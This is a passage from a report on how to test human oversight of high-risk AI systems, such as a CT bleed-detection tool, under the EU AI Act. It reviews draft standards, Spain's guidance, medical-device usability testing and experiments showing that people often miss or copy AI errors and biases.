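The draft is still open to change. The British edition, BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), came out on 30 July 2026. The German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), followed on 7 August, with a public enquiry until 7 October. BSI says the document is mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. In the CT example, it is meant more for the company that sells the tool than for the hospital.

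DIN sells the full text, and BSI lets people read and comment on the draft online. The table of contents, which DIN publishes separately, shows which subjects the draft covers but not what it requires. It has headings for "reaction timeframe" and for cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Both are sensible subjects, because a stop button is no use if harm occurs before anyone can press it. Another heading covers "overload and conflict". The functions for intervening have separate headings, "disregard", "override", "reverse" and "safe state transition", which closely follow the wording of Article 14.

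The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has no separate category for cases where a person approves every output, as the clinician at the CT screen does. These cases may fall under one of the three categories, but they are very common, so the final text should say which.

The draft has two headings on automation bias, one for awareness and another called "Testing for automation bias". The second seems to go further than Article 14, which requires only awareness. But both headings and the start of the next clause are on the same page, leaving little room for a detailed method with error rates and numbers of participants. It is also unclear from the heading who has to do the testing, or whether a provider could pass with a written assessment and no human participants.

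The framework's numbering has changed since older guidance was written. Part 1 was once titled "Logging, Transparency and Human Oversight", and some documents still refer to it for oversight. In the Slovenian edition, SIST's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), Part 1 is titled only "Logging".

ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is a separate international draft that is less closely tied to the Act. It was open for comment in Germany until 16 February 2026. Following its guidance would not in itself give a provider the legal presumption described above.

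### The Spanish guide

Spain's AI supervisory agency has published a free guide that providers can use (AESIA, 2025). It goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph and recommends measures for each, using two invented examples: an insulin pump whose AI proposes doses and a system that proposes amounts of public aid for families. The guide grew out of Spain's regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies develop AI systems in contact with the authorities. It isn't legally binding, and the version of 10 December 2025 predates the Digital Omnibus.

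In both examples the guide recommends that a person approve every output. A doctor checks each proposed dose before the patient loads the pump, and an official goes through the proposed payments one by one. AESIA generally prefers this arrangement for high-risk systems, even when there are many outputs to approve. Approving every output gives the overseer a chance to stop each error before it does harm, but it can also make checking routine. The guide sets no limit on how many cases one official should handle in a day.

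The guide also uses "human on the loop" for people who review and reverse actions after the system has taken them, while engineers usually use the term for live monitoring. Two companies could therefore tick the same box while overseeing their systems in quite different ways.

Some of the recommendations go beyond paperwork. Providers should give doctors, technicians and patients information in language that suits each group. The system should log both the action it proposed and the one the person finally took, which would make overrides much easier to study later. Training should include an assessment of what people have learned, and overseers should practise in a "forced error" mode, in which the system is set to make mistakes in a test environment.

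However, the evidence the guide lists is almost entirely descriptive. The guide ends with 32 items of documentation that can help a provider or deployer show compliance, all of them requirements, manuals or governance documents. For the forced-error mode, the item is a set of manuals that describe the function. No item records how many deliberate errors the overseers caught, so a provider could build the mode and file good manuals for it even if the overseers had missed most of the errors. Adding an item for these results would fix this with little extra work.

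### How medical device makers test an interface

The CT tool is a medical device, and makers of medical devices have tested interfaces under formal rules for years. The international standard IEC 62366-1, published in 2015 and amended in 2020, sets out the process. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews many devices before companies can sell them in the United States, explains what it expects in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). Both documents address "use errors", which are actions or failures to act that lead to a result the maker did not intend or the user did not expect. The term does not imply that the user is to blame.

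The maker begins by describing who will use the device, on which patients and in what surroundings. Emergency clinicians and radiologists would count as separate user groups for the CT tool because they differ in how well they read head scans unaided. The safety officer who watches for drift uses different screens and might form another group. The surroundings include the night shift, with interruptions and a queue of patients.

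The maker then works out how use could lead to harm and writes this up as use scenarios. A scenario is a sequence of tasks by a particular user in a particular setting, together with the device's responses. In one, the tool reports "no bleed" on a scan with a small bleed, and the clinician is called away and has to decide on returning whether to send the patient home. In another, the tool fails to process a scan and leaves the result box empty, and the clinician has to realise that the empty box does not mean the tool found no bleed. Under IEC 62366-1, the maker may test all the hazardous scenarios in the final evaluation or select some based on the severity of the possible harm.

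The FDA calls a task critical if doing it incorrectly or not at all could cause serious harm, including compromised medical care. Opening the right patient's scan would be a critical task, but exporting a monthly report would not.

The test's value for assessing oversight depends heavily on the list of critical tasks. If the maker includes "read the score" but leaves out "reject a wrong score", every clinician may pass without the test measuring whether they can correct the tool. The maker may not notice the gap, because operating most devices correctly leads to a good result.

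The next step is formative testing, which means running usability tests during design to find and fix problems. Testers can start with paper sketches. They usually work with a few people at a time and may ask them to think aloud. If three of six clinicians mistook the empty result box for a negative result, the designers could replace the box with the words "not analysed" and test again with new participants. A failure at this stage has minor consequences, so it makes sense to try the hardest scenarios early.

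The summative test is a usability test of the finished interface, meant to show that people can use it safely. The FDA asks for at least 15 participants from each distinct user group. They should resemble real users and not work for the maker. If real users will receive training, the participants should get similar training, then a break in which they can forget some of it. The break may last an hour or several days. They then work through the scenarios in realistic conditions without help. The FDA does not accept thinking aloud at this stage because people do not normally work that way. When a critical task depends on knowledge that participants cannot easily act out, such as which patients the tool is unsuitable for, the testers ask questions instead.

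The testers record use errors, difficulties and close calls (when a participant almost makes a mistake but recovers). Afterwards they ask the participants what happened and why. There is no general pass mark. For each error, the maker has to find the cause, judge how serious the harm could be, and decide whether a design change would reduce the risk. If so, the maker changes the design and tests the affected tasks again. Otherwise the maker has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable given the benefits.

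The FDA gives more weight to the severity of an error than to its frequency, and a fatal accident with a painkiller pump illustrates why. In *Programming Errors Contribute to Death from Patient-Controlled Analgesia* (2003), Vicente, Kada-Bekhaled and colleagues describe a 19-year-old woman who died of a morphine overdose after giving birth. A nurse had used a cassette five times as strong as the usual one, and the evidence suggested that the pump was still set for the weaker concentration. The researchers estimated that programming errors with this pump killed between one patient in 33,000 and one in 338,800. A test with 15 nurses has practically no chance of measuring such a low rate, but it can reveal that nurses get confused at the screen where they enter the concentration. A manufacturer that asks how much harm this confusion could do will redesign the screen.

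### What 15 participants can show

The usual justification for small usability tests is a short formula. If a problem affects a share p of users, each randomly chosen participant has a chance of 1 − p of not running into it. The chance that all n participants avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that it turns up at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table gives the result for tests of three sizes.

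| Share of users affected | 5 participants | 15 participants | 45 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 79% | 99% |
| 5% | 23% | 54% | 90% |
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 36% |

The top row is the source of the popular advice that five users are enough. Jakob Nielsen, a usability consultant, wrote in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users* (2000) that the average problem in the projects he had studied affected about 31% of users. But suppose half of an interface's problems affect 57% of users and the other half affect 5%. The average is still 31%, but five participants would find only about 61% of the problems, and most of those they missed would be the rarer ones.

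The number of problems a five-person test finds also depends on which five people happen to take part. In *Beyond the Five-User Assumption* (2003), Laura Faulkner tested 60 people and then drew random groups from the results. Some groups of five found 99% of the known problems and others only 55%. With 15 people, even the worst group found 90%. The FDA cites this study in its discussion of sample sizes. The study used ordinary software, and "known problems" means those that at least one of the 60 people ran into, so the percentages leave out rarer problems that none of them encountered.

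Finding a problem is also much easier than showing that it is rare. If all 15 participants do a task correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18% at 95% confidence. Supporting a claim that the rate is under 5% would take 59 participants, all succeeding. A summative test of the usual size is therefore good evidence that an interface has no common, glaring faults, but poor evidence for any particular hit rate.

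The formula works only if the test gives the problem a chance to appear, and a test of an AI system may not. Suppose the CT tool is wrong on 5% of scans, and the testers pick ten scans at random and show the same ten to everyone. The tool has a 60% chance of getting all ten right. In that case none of the 15 clinicians has an error to catch, and even an overseer who never looks at the scans would score perfectly. The testers therefore have to include wrong outputs deliberately and count the response to each as a critical task.

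Most tests of this kind would be better if each clinician were shown even one wrong output. If six of the 15 accepted a false "no bleed", the testers could use the interviews to find out whether those six had failed to open the relevant slice of the scan, misread the score or run out of time. The testers would then know what to repair, although they still could not estimate the hit rate precisely.

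### What tests of AI tools have measured

Device makers submit summative tests to regulators but have little reason to publish them, especially the failed ones. Published evaluations of AI tools for clinicians come mostly from researchers and vary widely in how much they reveal about oversight.

At one extreme, a system works without human oversight of its results, so there is no overseer to test. In *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System* (2018), Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues evaluated a system that checks for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist's reading. Staff at ten primary care sites, who had no experience of photographing eyes, took the pictures after four hours of training. The system could analyse the images of about 96% of patients. This is an impressive result for usability, but the staff only had to supply good pictures and did not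 have to judge whether the system's answer was right.

*BreastScreening-AI* (Calisto, Santiago and colleagues, 2022) comes closer. The researchers asked 45 clinicians from nine institutions to assess breast images with and without an AI assistant. With the assistant, false positives fell by 27% and false negatives by 4%, and the clinicians needed about three minutes less per patient. About 91% were satisfied with it. Times and opinions alone would not have shown that the assistant did little to reduce missed cancers. The comparison shows that the assistant helped the clinicians, but not how often they caught its mistakes. To measure that, the researchers would have had to separately score the cases that the assistant got wrong.

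Sometimes a test reveals a use for a control that its designers had not planned. In *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms* (2019), Cai, Reif and colleagues studied a system that finds tissue images similar to the one a pathologist is examining. After asking pathologists what they needed, they added controls for specifying what kind of similarity mattered. The pathologists preferred this version to a conventional one and were no less accurate with it. They also began to use the controls to test the algorithm and to work out whether a poor result came from its error or their own. An overseer of the CT tool might benefit from something similar, such as a way to see how the score changes when the tool ignores a blurred region. The new controls also increased the pathologists' trust in the algorithm, but people who trust an algorithm more do not necessarily check it better.

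Better reporting would make such studies more useful. In DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting early clinical studies of AI decision support, Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) ask researchers to describe how they evaluated usability, how often users agreed with the system, why users departed from its advice, and what errors the system and its users made. A provider could report the same details for a usability test. Agreement rates and override counts mean little unless the provider also reports which outputs were wrong.

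### Designing an oversight interface with overseers

All these tests start from an existing interface design. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops for an earlier stage, in which people tried an oversight task and then designed the interface they would have liked.

Four groups of three people took part, two groups from computer science and two from psychology. All twelve people had graded student work before. They were asked to oversee an AI system that had graded two exercises with 41 answers each. They had the answers on paper, the points awarded by OpenAI's o4-mini model and a sample solution. They had 20 minutes, less than 15 seconds per answer, so nobody could check everything properly. Each group discussed the experience and listed its needs, then met for a second two-hour session to build a paper model of an interface.

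Most participants began by grading each answer themselves and comparing their grade with the AI's, which they found slow and frustrating. One group said they did this out of habit because the layout looked so much like an ordinary exam. On reflection, participants in all four groups thought it more realistic to check only some answers, such as those with full marks, no marks or unusual content, where they expected the AI to do worse.

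A hospital that expects a clinician to save time by overseeing the CT tool will save very little if the clinician reads every scan from scratch. A clinician who reads only suspicious cases can catch the tool's errors only if they are among those cases. The participants' guess about extreme grades was reasonable, but they had little information about where the AI went wrong.

Participants also disagreed about which errors mattered. One looked for points that the AI had wrongly awarded, and felt bad about taking them away from students. Another in the same group looked for students who would fail because of an AI mistake, reasoning that too many points do no harm, and had a better experience of the task than the rest of the group. Two such overseers could review the same 82 answers and intervene on quite different ones, so the provider or deployer should tell overseers which errors to look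 for before anyone measures whether they find them.

The groups wanted to understand their role and the AI's reasoning, to do something meaningful, and to have contact with others, and their paper models reflected this. All four groups included ways to sort or filter the answers, and several added the AI's confidence scores so that they could start with the answers it was least certain about. One group proposed a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd student answers with fellow tutors. Another depicted the AI as a penguin that danced when a good answer appeared.

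The researchers combined these ideas with a psychological model of what makes work satisfying and produced twelve design considerations. They present these as points for reflection because improving one aspect can make another worse. For example, a human-like AI might make the work less lonely but could also increase bias. An overseer who uses confidence scores to check the AI's least certain answers first may never reach a wrong answer with a high score, a risk that the workshops could not reveal.

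This formative study was useful because it exposed a basic misunderstanding of the task that a satisfaction questionnaire might have recorded only as frustration. It had twelve participants, mostly students and doctoral researchers, so it cannot show how common the misunderstanding is. The researchers also did not test whether the new interfaces helped anyone catch more errors.

Some of the proposals need such a test before a provider adopts them. Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual answers and provided only a button to finish the whole task, so that overseers would not end up regrading every answer. This may well focus attention on the answers that need it, but the log would not show which answers the overseer had looked at. After a missed error, nobody could tell whether the overseer had misjudged the answer or never seen it.

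## Experiments on whether people catch the system's errors

In a controlled experiment, researchers know which of the system's outputs are wrong, so they can count how many errors people catch. They can also randomly assign people to different interfaces to see whether the design makes a difference. In most of these experiments, a person judges one case at a time, such as a scan or a job application, with the help of an AI recommendation that is sometimes wrong or biased.

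### What a complete experiment compares

To show synergy, an experiment must measure how well people do alone, how well the system does alone, and how well they do together. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) measured all three in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They gave 50 physicians an hour each for up to six written cases, and randomly assigned some of them to use a large language model (an AI system that generates text) in addition to the usual reference sources. As *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that may be due to chance. The model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

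So the physicians gained almost nothing from using a very good model, but these three numbers don't show why. The physicians may have rejected good suggestions, accepted bad ones or asked the model poor questions. To measure oversight, researchers have to report separately what people did with correct outputs and with wrong ones.

Testers also need to know how people would have done on the same cases without help, because some cases mislead physicians and AI systems alike. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians received AI suggestions while they were still questioning a simulated patient. The AI was wrong in 51 of 140 consultations, and the physicians followed it in 56.9% of those (95% confidence interval 43.3% to 69.5%). Without the AI, 40.4% made the same error. The best estimate of the harm from the AI's wrong suggestions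 is therefore the difference of about 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

### What 106 earlier experiments found

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two was better alone.

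People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI at the task, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. The second finding is a problem for human oversight, since organisations often buy a high-risk system because they expect it to be more accurate than their staff. Someone who is worse than the system at reading scans will probably also struggle to tell which of its readings are wrong.

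Gaube and colleagues cite *Why Highly Reliable Decision Support Systems Often Lead to Suboptimal Performance* (Rieger, Onnasch and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that overseers both miss inaccurate outputs and add errors of their own.

However, accuracy does not show how severe the mistakes were. The pooled average also combines results for correct and wrong outputs, and it gives little information about discrimination. Several newer experiments examine these issues directly, often with professionals as participants.

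### Biased recommendations in hiring and lending

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to screen job applicants. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were qualified, and the researchers had checked beforehand that their CVs were about equally strong. Two of these four were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the group. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified.

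Every participant did one round without AI and three with simulated recommendations, which were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias was based on the racial bias of real language models when they rank CVs. The table shows the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner.

| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often people favoured white candidates |
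|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

People copied the moderate bias almost exactly. The severe bias shifted their choices by about 40 percentage points compared with no AI (p < 0.01). The results for low-status jobs were similar, though not all the differences were statistically significant. Participants with a low opinion of the AI were only partly protected from its bias. When the AI was severely biased against white candidates for high-status jobs, even participants who rated its recommendations as poor were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates than they were without AI.

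The experiment is a limited test of error detection because participants had little chance to notice a pattern of bias. The AI recommended qualified people in each round, so its advice looked reasonable, and each participant saw only three rounds with recommendations, each with a different degree of bias. The results show that people readily pass on a bias they cannot see. An employer would probably have to look at totals across many decisions to find it, and asking recruiters to review each screen more carefully would do little.

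Professionals followed the AI much less in an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a lending game. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

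About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" system, which ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" system that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers explained this difference to the participants. The screen also showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade.

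Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic, discriminatory one. This weak influence still changed the overall outcome. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. With the fair system they no longer did, and with the generic system they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair system did not remove bias by nationality, because the professionals overrode it partly to suit their own preferences.

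Most participants would have earned significantly more if they had always followed the AI, whichever version they had. The generic version was more accurate, at about 91% against 85% in the researchers' own validation. A bank employee who rejected its advice in order to treat women fairly might therefore correct a discriminatory output but also choose a worse borrower. Whether this counts as a hit depends on the employer's standard. In interviews afterwards, 13 of the professionals said that in such conflicts they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and that they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

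It is unclear why Wilson and colleagues found such close copying when Gaudeul and colleagues found so little. Gaudeul and colleagues' European participants were professionals, but they also had money at stake, had stated their own preferences beforehand and knew which system used gender and nationality. Wilson and colleagues hid the purpose of their study. In an exploratory analysis, they found no sign that participants with hiring experience resisted the bias better, so professional experience may not be the main reason for the difference.

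### Errors that experts should be able to see

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a grading error that should have been easy to catch. Each teacher saw one student exercise with five answers, already marked right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The correct grade was 8 in one version, where four answers were right, and 2 in the other, where only one was. Some teachers read that a colleague had proposed the grade, and others that an AI system had.

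A teacher who kept the grade of 5 would have been three points off. When the grade was too harsh, teachers were off by about 1.4 points on average if it was labeled as a colleague's and about 1.6 if it was labeled as an AI's. When it was too generous, the label made no significant difference. Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label increased the error for harsh grades by 22%, based on a regression estimate of 0.30 points (p < 0.01). The difference between the two averages is smaller, at 0.2 points, or about 14%.

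The AI label clearly contributed to the error, but it accounts for only a small part of it. Teachers also failed to correct a colleague's harsh grade fully, which suggests that any proposed grade pulls people towards it. A school that replaced the AI with a human first marker would still have most of the error. None of the proposed grades in the experiment were correct, so it cannot show whether the teachers who changed the 5 were good at recognising errors or just inclined to change grades.

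Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) used both correct and wrong suggestions in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

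| Radiologists | AI suggestion correct | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well when the AI was right, so a test with only correct suggestions would have found almost no benefit from experience. Experience helped when the AI was wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists were then right less than half the time.

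On a set of 40 mammograms with 12 wrong suggestions, these rates imply that the inexperienced radiologists would get about 62% right and the very experienced ones about 71%, compared with 70% for the AI alone. So having the inexperienced radiologists check the AI would make the results worse, and having the very experienced ones check it would leave them about the same. The study does not show how often the radiologists would have rated the same mammograms wrongly without a suggestion, so the table probably somewhat overstates the AI's influence.

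### Explanations and confidence displays

Designers often add an explanation to help people judge whether an output is right. In the CT tool, this might be a coloured area over the suspected bleed. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, and more detailed experiments suggest why.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues showed 457 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI and fell by 11.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 15.5) with a biased AI model. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had used, accuracy fell by 9.1 points. The difference of about 2 points was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).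 Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) found similar results in five experiments on personnel selection with 1,403 students and human resources employees. Participants failed to dismiss wrong advice, and heatmaps or charts did little to help.

*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In signal detection terms, the explanations raised people's threshold for rejecting an output without making them better at recognising errors. A provider that tested the CT tool only on cases where the tool was right would mistake the higher acceptance rate for an improvement.

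There are exceptions, and the most useful ones make checking easier. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), 731 people solved mazes with AI help. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. A coloured area that takes the clinician straight to the relevant slice of the scan might help in the same way. It would help much less when the tool misses a bleed, because the tool would not highlight it.

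The form of the explanation may also matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compares different ways for a language model to explain a diagnosis to a physician. Such comparisons are useful, but a provider should still report results separately for cases where the diagnosis is wrong, because a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis could easily persuade people more than the diagnosis alone would.

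Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine describe an experiment in which people did not learn from experience to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even when they received an explanation of how it worked.

People can use confidence displays, such as "92% sure", to decide how much weight to give each output. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested these displays on an income-prediction task. The scores helped participants trust the AI more when it was more likely to be right, but this was not enough to improve the decisions they made with it. Participants also needed knowledge that the AI lacked, because without it they had no better answer to replace a doubtful output.

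Displays of confidence scores can point overseers to errors only if the system is less confident when it is wrong. Testers should therefore include errors with high confidence scores and report separately the share of these that overseers catch.

Some trials combine a confidence display with something else. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, is a randomised trial that gives physicians a figure for the model's general accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Comparing them with physicians who get neither can show whether the combination works, but not which part a provider should build.

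### Deciding first, and having to wait

Another approach is to make people form their own view before they see the AI's. In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues asked participants to judge defendants in simulated criminal cases. Wrong AI support made their judgements less accurate, particularly when they saw it before making their own. A plausible reason is that people who have already reached a view can compare the output with it.

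*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists, some of whom recorded a provisional finding before they saw the AI's. Those radiologists were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. This looks more like a higher threshold for agreement than a better ability to tell good outputs from bad ones. The radiologists who decided first also found the AI less useful. Surprisingly, they did not take longer.

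In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three ways to slow people down when they use an AI's suggestions. They asked 199 participants to make choices about the nutritional content of meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it to appear, and others saw it only if they asked. With the three designs combined, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than with ordinary explanations, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy thinking hard, and an employer can't assume that all its staff do.

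This is a strong reason not to choose an oversight interface by satisfaction scores. It is also a practical problem, because a clinician who dislikes a forced pause may look at another screen until it ends, or enter "no bleed" as a provisional finding for every patient to see the AI's answer. Testers can check for this by comparing the provisional findings with the true diagnoses. If the findings become less accurate over a shift, clinicians are probably treating the step as a formality.

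### Warnings about AI errors

The simplest way to remind overseers of automation bias is to warn them that the system makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested such warnings in three experiments. In the first, 175 university students classified 60 images of tissue as positive or negative, depending on whether most of the cells were dark or light. The AI was wrong on ten of the images (16.7%). All ten had 40% dark and 60% light cells, so the AI had a consistent bias.

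Before starting, one group of participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy.

| What the students read | Wrong outputs they caught | Comparable correct outputs they rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 20% are wrong | 87% | 7% |
| 80% are correct | 80% | 6% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 71% | 5% |

The last column covers the images with 60% dark and 40% light cells, which were about as hard to classify as the ones the AI got wrong. On the other images, students in every group rejected almost no correct outputs.

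The warning about errors seems to have helped, though the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The only significant difference was between students who read about errors and those who read nothing, in the second half of the AI-assisted phase (p = 0.022). When the researchers analysed the whole phase and allowed for which colour counted as positive, the difference between the groups was no longer significant (p = 0.068).

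Vicente and Matute found no effect of the warning on how students judged correct outputs. Calculated roughly from the group averages in the table, d′ rises from 2.2 with no information to 2.6 with the error warning, and the criterion c falls from about 0.5 to 0.2. The warning may therefore have made the students a little better at recognising errors and more willing to reject outputs. These estimates could easily change in a larger study.

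A small rise in false alarms could outweigh the benefit of a warning. If the CT tool were wrong on 50 of 1,000 scans and a warning raised the hit rate by 16 percentage points, as in this experiment, clinicians would catch eight more errors. But if they also rejected one more in every hundred correct outputs, they would create nine or ten new errors, assuming every rejection reverses the result. An experiment with 175 students is too small to rule out a rise of that size.

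In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also reduced how much students adopted the AI's bias. The third experiment added a group that worked without AI, and students who used the biased AI with the warning still made more errors than that group.

Knowing the error rate did not by itself stop people from accepting wrong outputs. The students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate at 22.3%, closer to the truth than either of the other groups, yet they accepted the most wrong outputs. Overseers could therefore do well on a provider's quiz about the tool's accuracy and still follow its errors.

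### Training

Training that only teaches people about AI has had mixed results. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a 2025 randomised trial of physicians already trained in AI. Its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, records 50 participants. Physicians who received some wrong AI recommendations diagnosed less accurately than those who received only correct ones. The trial shows that trained physicians are still vulnerable to wrong recommendations, but it does not show whether the training helped, because all the participants had been trained. It also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the physicians given wrong advice did worse than they would have done alone.

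Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test, which employers already use as training against bias, before screening the CVs. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Participants who took it appeared to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about 13% more often. But none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant, so an employer should not rely on this training.

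Letting people experience the system's failures looks more promising. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people manage a simulated process with a computer aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly. The researchers cautioned that this may not entirely prevent people from following wrong advice. The experiment gives some support to Spain's guide to the AI Act, which recommends a similar "forced error" mode.

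Vicente and Matute note earlier findings that a bad first impression of an AI can make people too reluctant to use it. Training for the CT tool should therefore mix its typical errors with difficult cases that it gets right, and give feedback on both. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers in the teacher study, similarly argues that people need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to go wrong, because telling them that AI makes mistakes is not enough.

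The evidence on these changes is uneven, but it supports a rough comparison:

| Change | Effect on wrong outputs | Effect on correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | People usually catch no more, unless checking becomes much easier | People often accept more |
| Confidence displays | Probably help only if the system is less sure when it is wrong | Little direct evidence |
| Deciding first | People accept fewer | People also accept fewer |
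| Forced pauses | People accept fewer, as part of a group of slowing designs | Unclear |
| Warnings about errors | People catch somewhat more | No measured change, but studies are small |
| Practice with failures | People check more | Too many failures may cause distrust |

A provider with a limited budget should probably begin with a specific warning and practice with known errors, because both are cheap and neither slows every case. Having people decide before they see the system's output is better suited to work where a false alarm leads to little more than a second look.

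### Students, short sessions and frequent errors

A common objection is that these experiments do not resemble real work. Many participants are students or online volunteers who risk nothing, finish in under an hour and see far more errors than they would on the job. A consultant radiologist with a real patient might be much more careful.

The studies of professionals answer part of this objection. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones, but still followed many of them. In Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians gave a treatment to fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to it. The results showed that the classification was wrong, but the physicians struggled to learn from these results, as non-experts had in earlier research. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of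 humanness* describes a study in which incorrect AI recommendations made 223 healthcare professionals significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

But professional status is a poor predictor of who will challenge an AI system. According to Monash Business School, the Greek teachers least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade were the younger, more highly qualified and more technologically confident ones. Expertise in the particular task seems to help more than general education or comfort with technology. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not of specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the gains. A hospital's junior staff are likely to benefit most from AI on average, but they are also the least able to catch its errors.

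In the European hiring and lending experiment, by contrast, professionals ignored good advice as well as bad. Experiments with professionals therefore show that people often fail to tell good AI outputs from bad ones, and that whether they accept too many or too few depends on the task and the setting.

The objection about frequent errors is harder to answer. The AI was wrong on 30% of the later mammograms, about 36% of the simulated consultations and every one of the teachers' grades. Tools in use should be wrong much less often. Because people miss more targets when targets are rare, a radiologist who catches 45% of frequent errors may well catch a smaller share in ordinary work. On the other hand, real overseers can learn a tool's weak spots over months, ask a colleague for a second opinion and see what happens to the patient. These experiments mostly leave out such help, so they don't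 show how far it makes up for the rarity of errors.

Short sessions probably make people look more vigilant than they are. Wilson and colleagues' participants saw three sets of recommendations, and the European professionals saw 12 pairs of applicants. Even Vicente and Matute's students saw only 60 images with AI help, and those who had no warning followed more wrong advice as they went on. A clinician may see 60 scans every day with a tool that has been right every time so far.

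## Trials in which the system acts and the person must step in

In the experiments on AI recommendations, nothing happened until the person decided. If the hospital lets the CT tool sort incoming patients by itself, a patient with a missed bleed stays at the back of the queue unless the clinician watching the tool steps in. A test of this arrangement has to measure how quickly the clinician intervenes as well as how accurately, because a correct intervention that comes an hour late is a failure.

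### How nuclear regulators test a control room

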